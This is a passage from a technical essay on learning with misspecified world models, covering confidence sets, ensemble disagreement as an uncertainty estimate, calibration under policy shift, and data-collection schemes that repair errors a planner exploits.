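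If the learner knows that some model in its class is within ζ of the truth everywhere, it can widen its confidence set enough to keep that model. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) does this by adding ζ√*d* to the confidence radius, where *d* is the number of features. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a widened set limits regret over *K* attempts to the order of √*K* + *K*ζ, apart from factors for the complexity of the problem. This bound holds even if ζ limits only the average error over the situations that each policy reaches.

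### Why the alarm misses errors about untried actions

A set of models can also stay non-empty while the learner keeps losing reward. Suppose *M*₁ predicts (0.5, 0.3) and *M*₂ predicts (0.2, 0.4), while the true averages are still 0.5 and 0.8. The learner optimistically takes action 1, and the absolute test soon rejects *M*₂. *M*₁ is a decoy that predicts action 1 correctly, so it keeps passing, apart from occasional false alarms, and the learner loses 0.3 per round. No test on the learner's data can detect this loss, because the learner has no data on action 2.

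Under some decision rules, adding the true model to the candidates may not help. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that acts on one model at a time and switches only if the data are sufficiently more likely under a rival. Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model would reach with positive probability. This persistence also requires the agent's initial beliefs to be close enough to the equilibrium. The true model then predicts nearly the same outcomes for the actions taken, so the agent has no reason to switch.

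Ba applies this to investors and finds that very gloomy beliefs about stocks tend to outlast very rosy ones, because pessimists stay out of the market while optimists trade and learn. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine draw a similar contrast between false beliefs that lead a government to try a new policy and those that keep it from trying one.

An optimistic learner would try action 2 if the true model were added to its set, but the results of action 1 give no sign that this model is missing. Only trials of action 2 could show that, which is why some guarantees that don't assume realizability rely on added exploration data.

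## Do the uncertainty estimates used with learned world models include the truth?

The guarantees so far assume that a confidence set is given. For learned world models, this set is usually the band μ ± βσ. *SOMBRL* (2025), which presents an optimistic method for such models, shows that the band has coverage if it comes from a Gaussian process, the statistical model used in GP-UCB, and the model's smoothness assumptions hold. There is rarely a comparable proof for neural networks.

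Engineers usually rely on ensemble disagreement instead. They train several networks on much the same data from different random starting weights, and use the spread of the predictions as σ. The networks should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but can differ elsewhere. For some ensembles, *Quantile of Means* (2026) proves that a suitable quantile of the estimates is optimistic with high probability. The usual neural ensemble has no such proof, so only experiments can show whether its σ is large enough.

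### Ranking errors and bounding them

Uncertainty estimates can be far too small even when they rank errors correctly. Suppose the delivery service considers three new roads, each with an estimated success rate of 50%, while route A still succeeds 60% of the time.

| Road | True success rate | Disagreement σ | Top of the band μ ± σ | Top of the band μ ± 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal road | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
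| Hill road | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Coast road | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Disagreement ranks the three errors in the correct order. But with β = 1, every band excludes the true rate and has an upper end below 0.60, so the optimistic service never tries the roads. Multiplying σ by five doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the service try the coast road first. A band of ±0.30 for all three roads would not rank the errors, but the service would still find the coast road after wasting some trips on the canal road.

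The optimistic guarantee therefore needs bounds, while a good ranking makes the search more efficient. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* requires the bounds to hold simultaneously for every predicted quantity, situation, action and attempt. Without this condition, according to the paper, a model's uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. The condition is stronger than necessary, because a loss can stay hidden only if every model in the set undervalues the truly best plan, but nobody knows in advance which situations that plan will visit, so the condition can't be limited to them.

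### Intervals that are too narrow

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both properties on a publicly released world model of a four-legged robot. Five networks predict the robot's next state, a list of 45 numbers, and the system uses their disagreement to penalise risky behaviour when it trains a controller inside the model. Singh compared the predictions with 20 non-overlapping stretches of recorded movement.

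If errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 68% of outcomes would fall within ±σ of the prediction. At 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, only 4.6% did. Singh calls this share coverage, but it measures how often individual outcomes fall within the range, not whether the confidence set contains the true model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Disagreement also ranked the errors better than the step count did, so the correlation is not only due to disagreement and error both growing over time.

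The 100-step figure overstates the problem for an optimistic planner like Curi and colleagues', which needs only a one-step band because it reapplies the band at every imagined step. The released robot code gives all five networks the same average prediction as their next input, so the spread at step 100 is still a one-step spread. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the hit rate rose to 33%. But the one-step band was also too narrow. Its hit rate was 16%, and σ would have had to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68%.

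One reason is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only in how they use the shared part's output. Independently trained networks did better, but in every comparison Singh made, the squared one-step error was 2.6 to 174 times what the spread implied. Disagreement also leaves out random variation in the robot's motion, which may explain some of the misses. A confidence set for the average next state would not have to include that variation. The evidence comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data trained the released model, so the test data may overlap with its training data.

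### Networks that share a blind spot

A larger multiplier helps little where all the networks make the same wrong prediction. Suppose the service trains ten models of route X, each on a random half of its records, and each model estimates a single success rate for the whole day. All ten estimates will be near 65%, although the true rate is 90% in the morning and 40% in the afternoon. As records accumulate, the disagreement between the models shrinks toward zero, but their errors stay at 25 percentage points.

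Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a blind spot of this kind in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts how a robot's actions will change the features of a camera image. A separate, fixed vision network produces the features. In the simulated test task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and ran 200 pairs of simulations for each change they studied. Both runs in a pair had the same start and actions, but the change occurred partway through only one. The predictors used three real images to predict one step ahead. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

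| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Gap between predicted and observed features | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The predictors' disagreement could not have responded to the shove immediately, because they had not yet received an image of it. But two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was only 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm that goes off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting, which does not affect how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

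Three consecutive images contain evidence of how the block is sliding, but the predictors barely use it. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, and friction never varied. The latest image and the action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next image. Learning about friction would barely have reduced the training error, and all three predictors make much the same mistake on the slippery floor.

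Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, since different starting weights cannot supply information that none of the networks uses. They tested only one task. They also trained their predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, but that model made equally little use of the block's motion.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) report a similar case with a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

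Both experiments change the world after training, but the guarantee for optimistic exploration assumes a fixed world. The same mistake could arise in a fixed world if the training data did not include the slippery region and nothing in the images marked it as unfamiliar. If such a region were better than predicted, the networks' predictions would be similar and all too low, so an optimistic learner would have little reason to go there.

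Disagreement can also become a poor guide to which predictions have larger errors when actions are unfamiliar. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors of a simulated running robot, all built on the same fixed image features. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random. In a follow-up, the correlation weakened as either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar.

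This would fit a shared blind spot, but Vakalis does not identify the cause or measure whether the intervals were wide enough. Not every world model loses the ranking. For two other kinds, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417 across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. But an exploring learner deliberately tries unfamiliar actions, so it depends on the ranking under the conditions where the first five predictors lost it.

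Over longer imagined runs, disagreement can fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of world model used in the Dreamer family of learning systems on four simulated control tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon dropped to its usual level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing over 50 steps. The imagined runs seem to drift toward situations common in the training data, where the networks agree. The runs also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

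An optimistic learner that acted on these overestimates would discover they were wrong, but a learner that only trains inside the model would not. Khan and Šiljak saw no such drop in disagreement in DINO-WM. It kept rising over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with error fell from 0.56 at step 1 to 0.22 by step 15.

### Uncertainty about the wrong quantity

Even a well-sized interval can guide decisions poorly if it describes something that matters little to the outcome. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner compared 50 action sequences, and Wang penalised ensemble disagreement to keep the robot out of danger. Over 200 episodes per setting, the robot collided in 26% of episodes without the penalty, 30% with a moderate penalty and 34% with a strong one. The margins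 of error on these rates are six or seven percentage points either way, so the increase is uncertain, but the results show no sign that the penalty reduced collisions as intended.

Wang reports that the models' uncertainty estimates matched the size of their errors, so narrow intervals do not explain the result. The disagreement was between predictions of how the robot's state would change, and its correlation with the robot's closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative, because the model predicts an obstacle's effect well once the robot has detected it. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a predictable path beside an obstacle over a less predictable one through open space.

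Penalties based on other signals worked much better with the same planner and world model. With the strong penalty, collisions fell to 1% when the planner used distances to obstacles that the robot's laser sensor had detected, and to 11% when it used the estimated time to a collision. A small network trained on records of past collisions cut the rate to 14%. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and costs jump, as they do in a collision.

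This failure comes from how the planner uses the uncertainty estimate σ. The exploration bonus in Neu and Pike-Burke's analysis counts only uncertainty that could raise a plan's value. A planner that adds or subtracts raw model disagreement counts uncertainty regardless of its effect on the plan's value.

### Widths fitted to observed errors

If disagreement ranks errors well but has the wrong scale, the designer can compare it with real errors and multiply it by a factor that corrects the scale. Singh fitted a separate factor for each number of steps on nine episodes of the robot data and tested the factors on the tenth. The ±σ band then contained within ten percentage points of the intended 68% of outcomes at every horizon. The ±2σ band still contained only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Those large errors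 matter most for exploration, since an agent loses the most reward when it misses a plan that the model badly undervalues.

Singh trained models and tested them on episodes they had not seen, with mixed results. The pooled hit rate at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks came close enough to the target. An average hit rate is also a much weaker guarantee than the bound that optimistic exploration needs. If each of the robot's 45 state values independently had a 95% chance of falling inside its interval, all 45 would do so only about 10% of the time. The values are related, so the real figure would probably be higher.

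A fitted width also depends on the policy that supplied the data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, studied this with a released DINO-WM model and 192 one-step records from a real robot arm. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width so that a chosen share of the errors in a calibration sample falls inside it. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 90.2% when the test data resembled the calibration data, but 55.0% when the test data shifted strongly toward larger movements. The model and the physics were the same in both tests, but the second included more of the movements that the model predicts badly.

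Mittal and Gupta brought the hit rate back to 90.9% by giving each calibration error the weight

*w*(*s*, *a*) = (chance of situation *s* and action *a* under the new policy) / (chance under the old policy).

An error on a movement that is 20 times as common under the new policy therefore counts 20 times as much. This weighting reduces precision. At the strongest shift, 500 calibration records gave only about as much precision as 73 equally weighted ones. The method also requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes. If the old policy never takes an action, the denominator is zero and the method gives no usable width, so it cannot help an optimistic learner judge an entirely new action. Because the 90% target is an average, the hit rate may be much lower in the situations a planner picks out.

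Cao and Bansal estimate uncertainty from past prediction errors rather than from disagreement. Their safety filter compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. It tends to widen its interval when the inferred state falls outside it (a miss) and narrow it otherwise, then judges each proposed action by the worst state inside the interval. If they didn't cap the interval's width, the share of misses would approach the chosen target however the physics changed. With their target of 20%, the uncapped rule guarantees a share within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000.

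The new filter was tested in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing method. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, a filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but often stalled the arm before it finished the task. The new filter can react to an error only after it appears. Like the tests that a decoy passes, it has no data on actions the robot has never taken.

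### Exploring with imperfect uncertainty

These experiments cover a handful of systems, mostly in simulation, and none let an optimistic learner collect new data by acting on the uncertainty estimates. The closest test concerns value functions, which predict the total reward that follows an action without predicting the states in between. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, first tried an ensemble of ten networks on a simple curve-fitting problem. The disagreement between the networks collapsed in the gaps between clusters of data, even though they had no information about the curve there.

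To prevent this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues add a different fixed random function to each prediction and train the networks to cancel it wherever there are data. Away from the data, the random functions remain and keep the predictions apart. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, combines this with changes to the training procedure. They tested it on three tasks where the only reward was for novelty. DEVOTE visited a larger share of the possible states than any competing method in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and it matched the best competitor on the third task. Without the added random functions, it visited a smaller share of the states in the maze and the running task.

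One competitor was an adapted version of the method in *SOMBRL*, which bases its exploration bonus on the uncertainty of a learned world model. It visited more states than undirected exploration in all three tasks, so an uncertainty estimate can improve exploration even when nobody has proved that it includes the truth. But we can't tell from the share of states visited which errors the learner corrected or whether its confidence set contained the true model. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also don't guarantee how accurate their uncertainty estimates are. Their method requires the designer to choose a lengthscale for the random functions, which is the same kind of assumption that can cause GP-UCB to go wrong.

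## What data repair a world model that a planner exploits?

The obvious way to repair an error that a planner exploits is to carry out the chosen plan, record what happens, and retrain the model on the result. This needs no uncertainty estimate, which helps because ensemble disagreement can be a poor guide for unfamiliar actions. But the new data contain only the actions the planner chooses, so those choices determine which errors the data can correct. The errors that matter here are false successes, which are overestimates that make a failing plan appear to work, and false failures, which are underestimates that make a working plan appear to fail.

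### Retraining on the planner's own runs

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* tried this repair on the robot arm whose world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The planner, called RP1, is a neural network that runs a draft plan through the world model and revises it eight times to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. It learned to do this entirely inside the world model, so its training never penalised plans that relied on the false prediction. A better search would only have found such plans more reliably.

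The researchers let trained copies of RP1 control the simulated arm for 3,600 episodes. They mixed these runs in equal parts with the original expert demonstrations, trained the world model on the mixture, and then retrained RP1 inside the corrected model. They did this for two world models, LeWM and PLDM.

| World model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.0% |
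| LeWM | rescaled score | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | tasks completed | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM | rescaled score | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The rescaled score comes from the same runs, but it counts 56% as zero and leaves 100% unchanged, because an arm that never moves already passes 56% of these tasks. Each trained planner attempted 150 test tasks, so the gain is about 12 more completed tasks for PLDM but only three or four for LeWM, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also between a model before and after extra training, so some of the improvement may come from more data of any kind.

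The researchers ran two rounds of the loop and, for each model, kept the round that scored better on separate validation tasks. PLDM's score rose from 83.25% after the first round to 90.33% after the second, but LeWM's did not improve (93.00%, then 92.75%). They report that imaginary grasps became much rarer in LeWM, but they write of exploitation that "characterizing when it recurs remains open".

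Exploitation might recur because correcting one overestimate lowers the score of the plans that relied on it, and the planner then switches to whichever plan now scores highest, which may depend on a different overestimate. With a short list of plans, this has to end, because each round removes at least one false success. An arm that can move in continuously many ways has no such list, so the number of rounds needed depends on how well the model generalises from one failed grasp to others.

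### Why false failures survive

Suppose the delivery service has three routes. Its model is right about route A, overrates route X, and underrates route Y, which is new. The service always takes the route with the highest predicted success rate and retrains on the results.

| Route | True success rate | Prediction before | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
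| X | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The service starts with X, finds that most deliveries fail, and corrects the estimate. It then moves to A, which performs exactly as predicted, and stays there. Retraining has raised the service's success rate from 0.30 to 0.60, but the corrected model is a decoy, so the service never tries Y.

Qu and colleagues prove a bound that shows what is missing. Let *M̂* be the world model, π the plan that scores highest under it, and π⋆ the truly best plan. Then

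*V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) − *V*(π, *M*⋆) ≤ [ *V*(π, *M̂*) − *V*(π, *M*⋆) ] + [ *V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) − *V*(π⋆, *M̂*) ].

This follows because the planner chose π, so *V*(π, *M̂*) is at least *V*(π⋆, *M̂*). The first bracket is how much the model overestimates the chosen plan's value, and the second is how much it underestimates the best plan's value. Before retraining, the brackets are 0.55 and 0.40, and the service loses 0.50 per delivery. After retraining, the brackets are 0 and 0.40, and the loss falls to 0.20. Data from the planner's own runs shrinks the first bracket, but only trips on Y can reliably shrink the second.

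In the RP1 loop, the expert half of the data can correct a false failure if the expert performed the underrated action. RP1 also keeps every action within 2.5 standard deviations of the average demonstrated action, so that the model's predictions stay close to its data. This probably prevents some exploitation, but it also stops RP1 from ever testing a good plan outside those limits.

Training may also change a neural network's predictions for plans that nobody tried. After training on many missed grasps, the network might predict misses more accurately everywhere, or it might start to predict that sound grasps fail too. A planner that avoids those sound grasps would collect no data to correct the new errors. We cannot tell from the success rates above whether this happened.

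### Failures that someone else stages

A self-driving car would have to crash to learn from its planner's own false successes. Qu and colleagues' system, SAFER, therefore gets much of its failure data from deliberately bad drivers in a simulator. Some are partly trained versions of a driving program. Others are competent drivers whose controls receive random noise or a scripted mistake, such as keeping the throttle on where an expert program would brake, or braking where it would drive on. A script that withholds braking starts only while the expert could still stop in time. Each episode continues until the simulator ends it, so the data include the consequences of the bad driving. The expert labels every situation with the action it would have taken and the value it expects from there.

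These data cover both going when the car should wait and waiting when it should go, whether or not the planner would have made either mistake. They include only the kinds of mistake that the designers thought of staging or that the weaker drivers made. Later training refines the model on batches that are half staged data and half the planner's own recent driving. The predictions of long-term value stay fixed during this stage because only the expert can supply their targets, so the planner's driving cannot correct mistakes in those predictions.

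### Half the data from a separate source

Both RP1 and SAFER mix new runs with older data in equal parts. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for such a mixture without assuming realizability, so no model in the class has to be true. This is what "agnostic" means in the title, and "system identification" is the engineering term for fitting a model to a machine's behaviour.

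Their method needs an exploration distribution, which is a way of sampling situations and actions that does not depend on the current model. It might come from an expert's demonstrations, for example, or from small random variations on a desired path. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It finds the best policy it can under the current model.
2. It collects transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation. Each one comes from the exploration distribution with probability 1/2 and from running the current policy otherwise.
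3. It adds them to all the earlier data and refits the model.

After many rounds, the learner keeps the best policy it found, π̂. The main theorem compares the total cost of π̂ with that of any other policy π′:

cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + ε_plan + *c*(π′) · *L* · (ε_model + ε_fit).

Here ε_plan is the planner's average failure to find the best policy under each model, and ε_model is the smallest average prediction error that any single model in the class can achieve on the combined data. ε_fit is the extra error from having to choose models before all the data are in. For many standard fitting methods, it goes to zero with more rounds. The factor *L* = γ*R*/(1 − γ)² converts prediction errors into costs, where *R* is the range of possible costs per step and each step of delay multiplies a cost by γ.

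The remaining factor, *c*(π′), is the mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between how often π′ takes an action in a situation and how often the exploration distribution samples that pair. If one exploratory delivery in ten goes by route Y, the coefficient for a policy that always uses Y is 10. If none go by Y, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee about Y. The exploration distribution therefore determines which false failures the method is guaranteed to find.

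The two-bracket bound explains why half the data come from the current policy and half from exploration. Each bracket is at most *L*/2 times the model's average prediction error along the path of that bracket's policy. For the current policy, this error can be measured directly on its own runs. For π′, it is at most *c*(π′) times the average error on the exploration data. A model that predicts both halves well therefore cannot greatly overrate the current policy or underrate π′.

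The theorem is most useful for short tasks. Suppose costs run from 0 to 1 per step, the mismatch coefficient is 2, and the model error is 0.01 out of a maximum of 2. With γ = 0.9, *L* is 90 and the allowance for model error is 1.8, out of a possible total cost of 10. With γ = 0.99, *L* is 9,900 and the allowance is 198, which exceeds the maximum possible total cost of 100.

Ross and Bagnell also analyse a learner that collects all its data from the exploration distribution at the start. The bound for this learner contains the mismatch coefficients of both the learned policy and π′. The learned policy's coefficient can be arbitrarily large, because that policy isn't known in advance and may favour situations with few data. The best precaution is often to sample every situation-action pair equally, but the bound then grows with the number of pairs.

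### Why the exploration data need a large share

The even balance matters most when no model in the class is fully correct. Suppose routes A and Y have true success rates of 0.60 and 0.80, and the delivery service can represent only two models of these routes.

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for Y | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.80 | Y |

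The service has been following the first model, so its own runs are all on A, while its exploratory trips are all on Y. If half the data are exploratory, the first model's average squared error is 0.50 × 0.40² = 0.08 and the second's is 0.50 × 0.10² = 0.005, so the service switches to the second model and the better route. If only 2% of the data are exploratory, the errors are 0.0032 and 0.0098, and the service keeps the first model. It switches once exploratory trips exceed about 6% of the data.

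An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round, so after 50 rounds of equal size, expert data makes up 2% of the total. This small share would do less harm if the model class contained the true model, because the true model would fit both the expert data and the data from later rounds.

Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The learner fitted linear models and had to make the helicopter hover in random gusts or fly in circles with its nose pointing at the centre. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, which the models could not represent, so realizability failed. The exploration data came from an expert controller, from the same controller with added noise, or from small variations around the desired path. Each round supplied 100 transitions for hovering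 and 500 for circling, and they repeated every experiment 20 times.

With every source of exploration data, the mixed method did better than collecting all the data from that source. For hovering, the mixed method always reached good performance eventually, while the one-source method did so with only one of the three sources in each version. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round.

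The mixed method also eventually hovered better than the expert. The expert's controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate near the hover position, but the gusts and the delay kept pushing the helicopter away from it. The learner's model was also linear, but it fitted the states the helicopter reached.

### A good policy or an inadequate model class

Under Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, either the learner finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the combined data, in which case the designer needs a better class. A learner that relies on one initial data set has no such guarantee, because its model can fit those data well and still lead to a poor policy.

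Both halves of this guarantee have conditions. "Good" means nearly as good as any policy that the exploration distribution samples well, so the learner can still miss an excellent plan that nobody demonstrated. The planner also has to solve each model properly. An inadequate model class can be hard to recognise when outcomes are random. For example, the earlier model with a single success rate for route X matches the overall average but misses the difference between morning and afternoon.

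*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that can extend its own model class. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A language model writes the world model as a Python program and revises it when a prediction fails. A plan that aims for reward tests the program where an error would matter most, but the paper points out that such a plan may never reach a rule the program cannot express.

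The agent therefore also counts how each type of object responds to each action, and experiments where the counts are low or inconsistent. It treats the games as deterministic, so getting different results in what looks like the same situation suggests that the program lacks some distinction. Removing this layer lowered the agent's score, which measures its efficiency relative to human players, by 20.24 percentage points.

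### Collecting data where support is missing

Ross and Bagnell leave the choice of exploration distribution to the designer. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, derive one from the gaps in the data. Their world models generate a short video of what would follow each action in a fixed list, and the planner favours actions whose predicted outcomes are good and which the recorded data contain often enough. Their method, CURE, first asks whether the planner would do at least as well as a rule that always takes some fixed action *b*. The certificate for *b* is

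certificate(*b*) = predicted advantage over *b* − ε̂ · (support gap).

The predicted advantage is how much better the planner does than *b* according to the world model. The term ε̂ is the model's estimated error on recorded clips not used for training. It leaves out errors that affect all actions equally, since these cannot change the ranking. The support gap measures how differently the planner and *b* choose actions, with more weight on actions that are rare in the data. CURE trusts the model if the certificate is above −τ for every action on the list, where τ is a tolerance chosen by the designer.

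For example, suppose the service plans to use route A, the model predicts 0.60 for A and 0.40 for route Z, and the estimated error is 0.05. If a fraction *p* of the records use Z and the rest use A, the support gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With 10% of the records on Z, the gap is 3.3, so the certificate is 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03 and the service can rely on its choice. With only 1% on Z, the gap is about 10 and the certificate is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The prediction for Z is the same in both cases, but in the second, too few records use Z for the service to rely on it.

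When the certificate fails, CURE looks for actions that have too little support and that the model ranks below the planner's choice, then carries them out and retrains on the results. An action has enough support if it appears in at least *n*/(*mM*) clips, where *n* is the number of clips in the data, *m* is the number of actions on the list, and the designer chooses *M*. With 10,000 clips, 20 actions and *M* = 10, the minimum is 50 clips, ignoring differences between scenes. An action with 12 clips is 38 short, and CURE samples actions in proportion to these shortfalls.

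This rule looks for false failures directly. Unlike an optimistic learner, CURE tries a low-ranked action because there are too few records of it, even if every network in an ensemble predicts failure. As a result, it also tries many actions that are in fact bad.

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 300 new clips for a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks across a table. Only 0.5% of the original clips departed from a default action. Regret is scaled so that the best action on the list scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

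| Source of the 300 new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| Actions with too few clips (CURE's rule) | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best in each scene | 0.34 |
| More of the original behaviour | 0.38 |
| Actions where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| Choices sampled from the planner, which stays close to the original behaviour | 0.41 |

Without new clips, regret was about 0.73. Testing the actions the model rated highest removed 0.39 of this, about nine-tenths of what CURE's rule achieved. So in this task, little of the regret came from false failures that those tests could not reveal. One likely reason is that the top-rated action differs from scene to scene, so testing it still covers much of the list. A planner that always faced the same scene, like the delivery service, would not get this variety.

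CURE's rule was also barely better than sampling all actions equally, because almost every action lacked data. Its advantage was clearer when the clip budget had to be split across data sets with different amounts of support. An even split needed 900 clips to reach the regret that CURE reached with 600.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether giving rare clips more weight in training could repair the model without new data. In the block-pushing task, when 5% of the clips departed from the default action, this weighting and a further adjustment toward the planner's own choices cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at 0.72 or 0.73. There were too few of these clips for the extra weight to help, although it did help at 0.5% in two of the other tasks.

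Average regret over four tasks with the scarcest data was 0.69 for the standard model, 0.61 for CURE without new clips, and 0.39 for the full CURE method. The closest competitor, a pessimistic rule that used ten world models and the same data, had a regret of 0.43.

The certificate separated good decisions from bad ones reasonably well. In the block-pushing task, it approved 22% of decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. But its guarantee depends on several assumptions:

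- The recorded clips are independent, and no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and its result. If drivers used Z only in dry weather, its recorded success rate would be misleading.
- The planner chooses one action from a fixed list for the whole video. The theory does not cover plans that react along the way.
- The estimated error ε̂ is accurate. If the model underrates Y by 0.40 and is right about A, the correct value is 0.20 and the certificate fails even if half the records use Y. But if nobody has used Y, the service can only guess this value from its records of A.
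- Someone can safely carry out the missing actions. For recorded videos of a real robot, Kim and colleagues could not do this, so they used a separate model to score the actions that the robot had not taken.

### Checking predictions the planner refuses

All these methods depend on carrying out actions, a limit that *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Its system logs every prediction that a robot's planner relies on, such as that the space around a corner is empty. It compares the prediction with what the robot later observes and keeps a success rate for each type of condition, region and time span. When comparable predictions have failed too often, the planner does not rely on the new one, and the robot takes a closer look or a shorter step. A prediction about a path that the robot never takes usually stays unchecked.

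To use its records for untried paths, the system must assume that tried and untried predictions in the same group fail equally often. Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone, where they could see both outcomes. Untried predictions failed more often, by an average of 1 percentage point for world models trained on a large amount of data, 5 points for a medium amount and 10 points for a small amount. In the worst group, the difference was 21 points. The records therefore overstated the model's reliability, especially when it was trained on little data.

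Random audits can measure this difference without the assumption. In a simple simulated navigation task, Li and colleagues let the robot act on a random 20% or 50% of the predictions it would otherwise have refused. At the two stricter thresholds, 31% to 34% of the audited predictions failed, compared with 17% to 21% of those the planner accepted. The refused predictions were riskier, but about two-thirds of them would have been correct, which the planner could not have learned from the predictions it accepted. In worlds with extra obstacles in one area, 50% to 77% of the audited predictions failed.

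Audits can also be used to estimate the failure rate across all predictions, if each audited result is weighted by the number of refused predictions it represents. Suppose the planner accepts 800 predictions, of which 160 fail, and refuses 200. It audits 20% of the refused predictions, and 13 of these 40 fail. Each audited prediction represents five refused ones, so the estimated failure rate is (160 + 5 × 13)/1,000, or 22.5%. The raw counts would give 173/840, or 20.6%, which is too low because it gives the refused predictions too little weight.

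Even these audits miss one kind of false failure. When the model predicts that a space is occupied, the planner avoids it without first considering whether to trust the prediction, so the prediction never enters the pool of refused predictions. If the model wrongly predicts a wall across a clear shortcut, an audit of that pool will not find the error.

On a real robot arm, the system replaced a refused push with a small probing push. The result tested the model's prediction for the probe but did not show whether the original push would have worked.

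### What 300 successful checks establish

Suppose engineers check 300 randomly chosen predictions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With *n* checks and no failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

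The result applies only to the distribution from which the engineers drew the checks. Suppose they drew them uniformly at random from a catalogue of 10,000 plans. The catalogue could contain 99 plans with bad predictions and still pass the audit one time in 20. If the bad predictions are overestimates, a planner that searches the whole catalogue for the highest score could choose one of those 99 plans every time.

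The limit weakens as the mismatch coefficient grows. If the planner chooses no plan more than 20 times as often as the audit did, a failure rate of 1% in the audit allows a rate of up to 20% in use. If it chooses some plans 100 times as often, the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules out any failure rate. The coefficient can be much larger than 100 for a planner that searches for weaknesses, as in safety verification.

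An audit of rejected plans has a similar limit. If 300 randomly chosen rejects all fail when someone tries them, then at most about 1% of the rejected plans would have worked. Among 10,000 rejected plans, almost 100 could still work, and one of them could be the best plan available. The audit has a 3% chance of including any particular plan.

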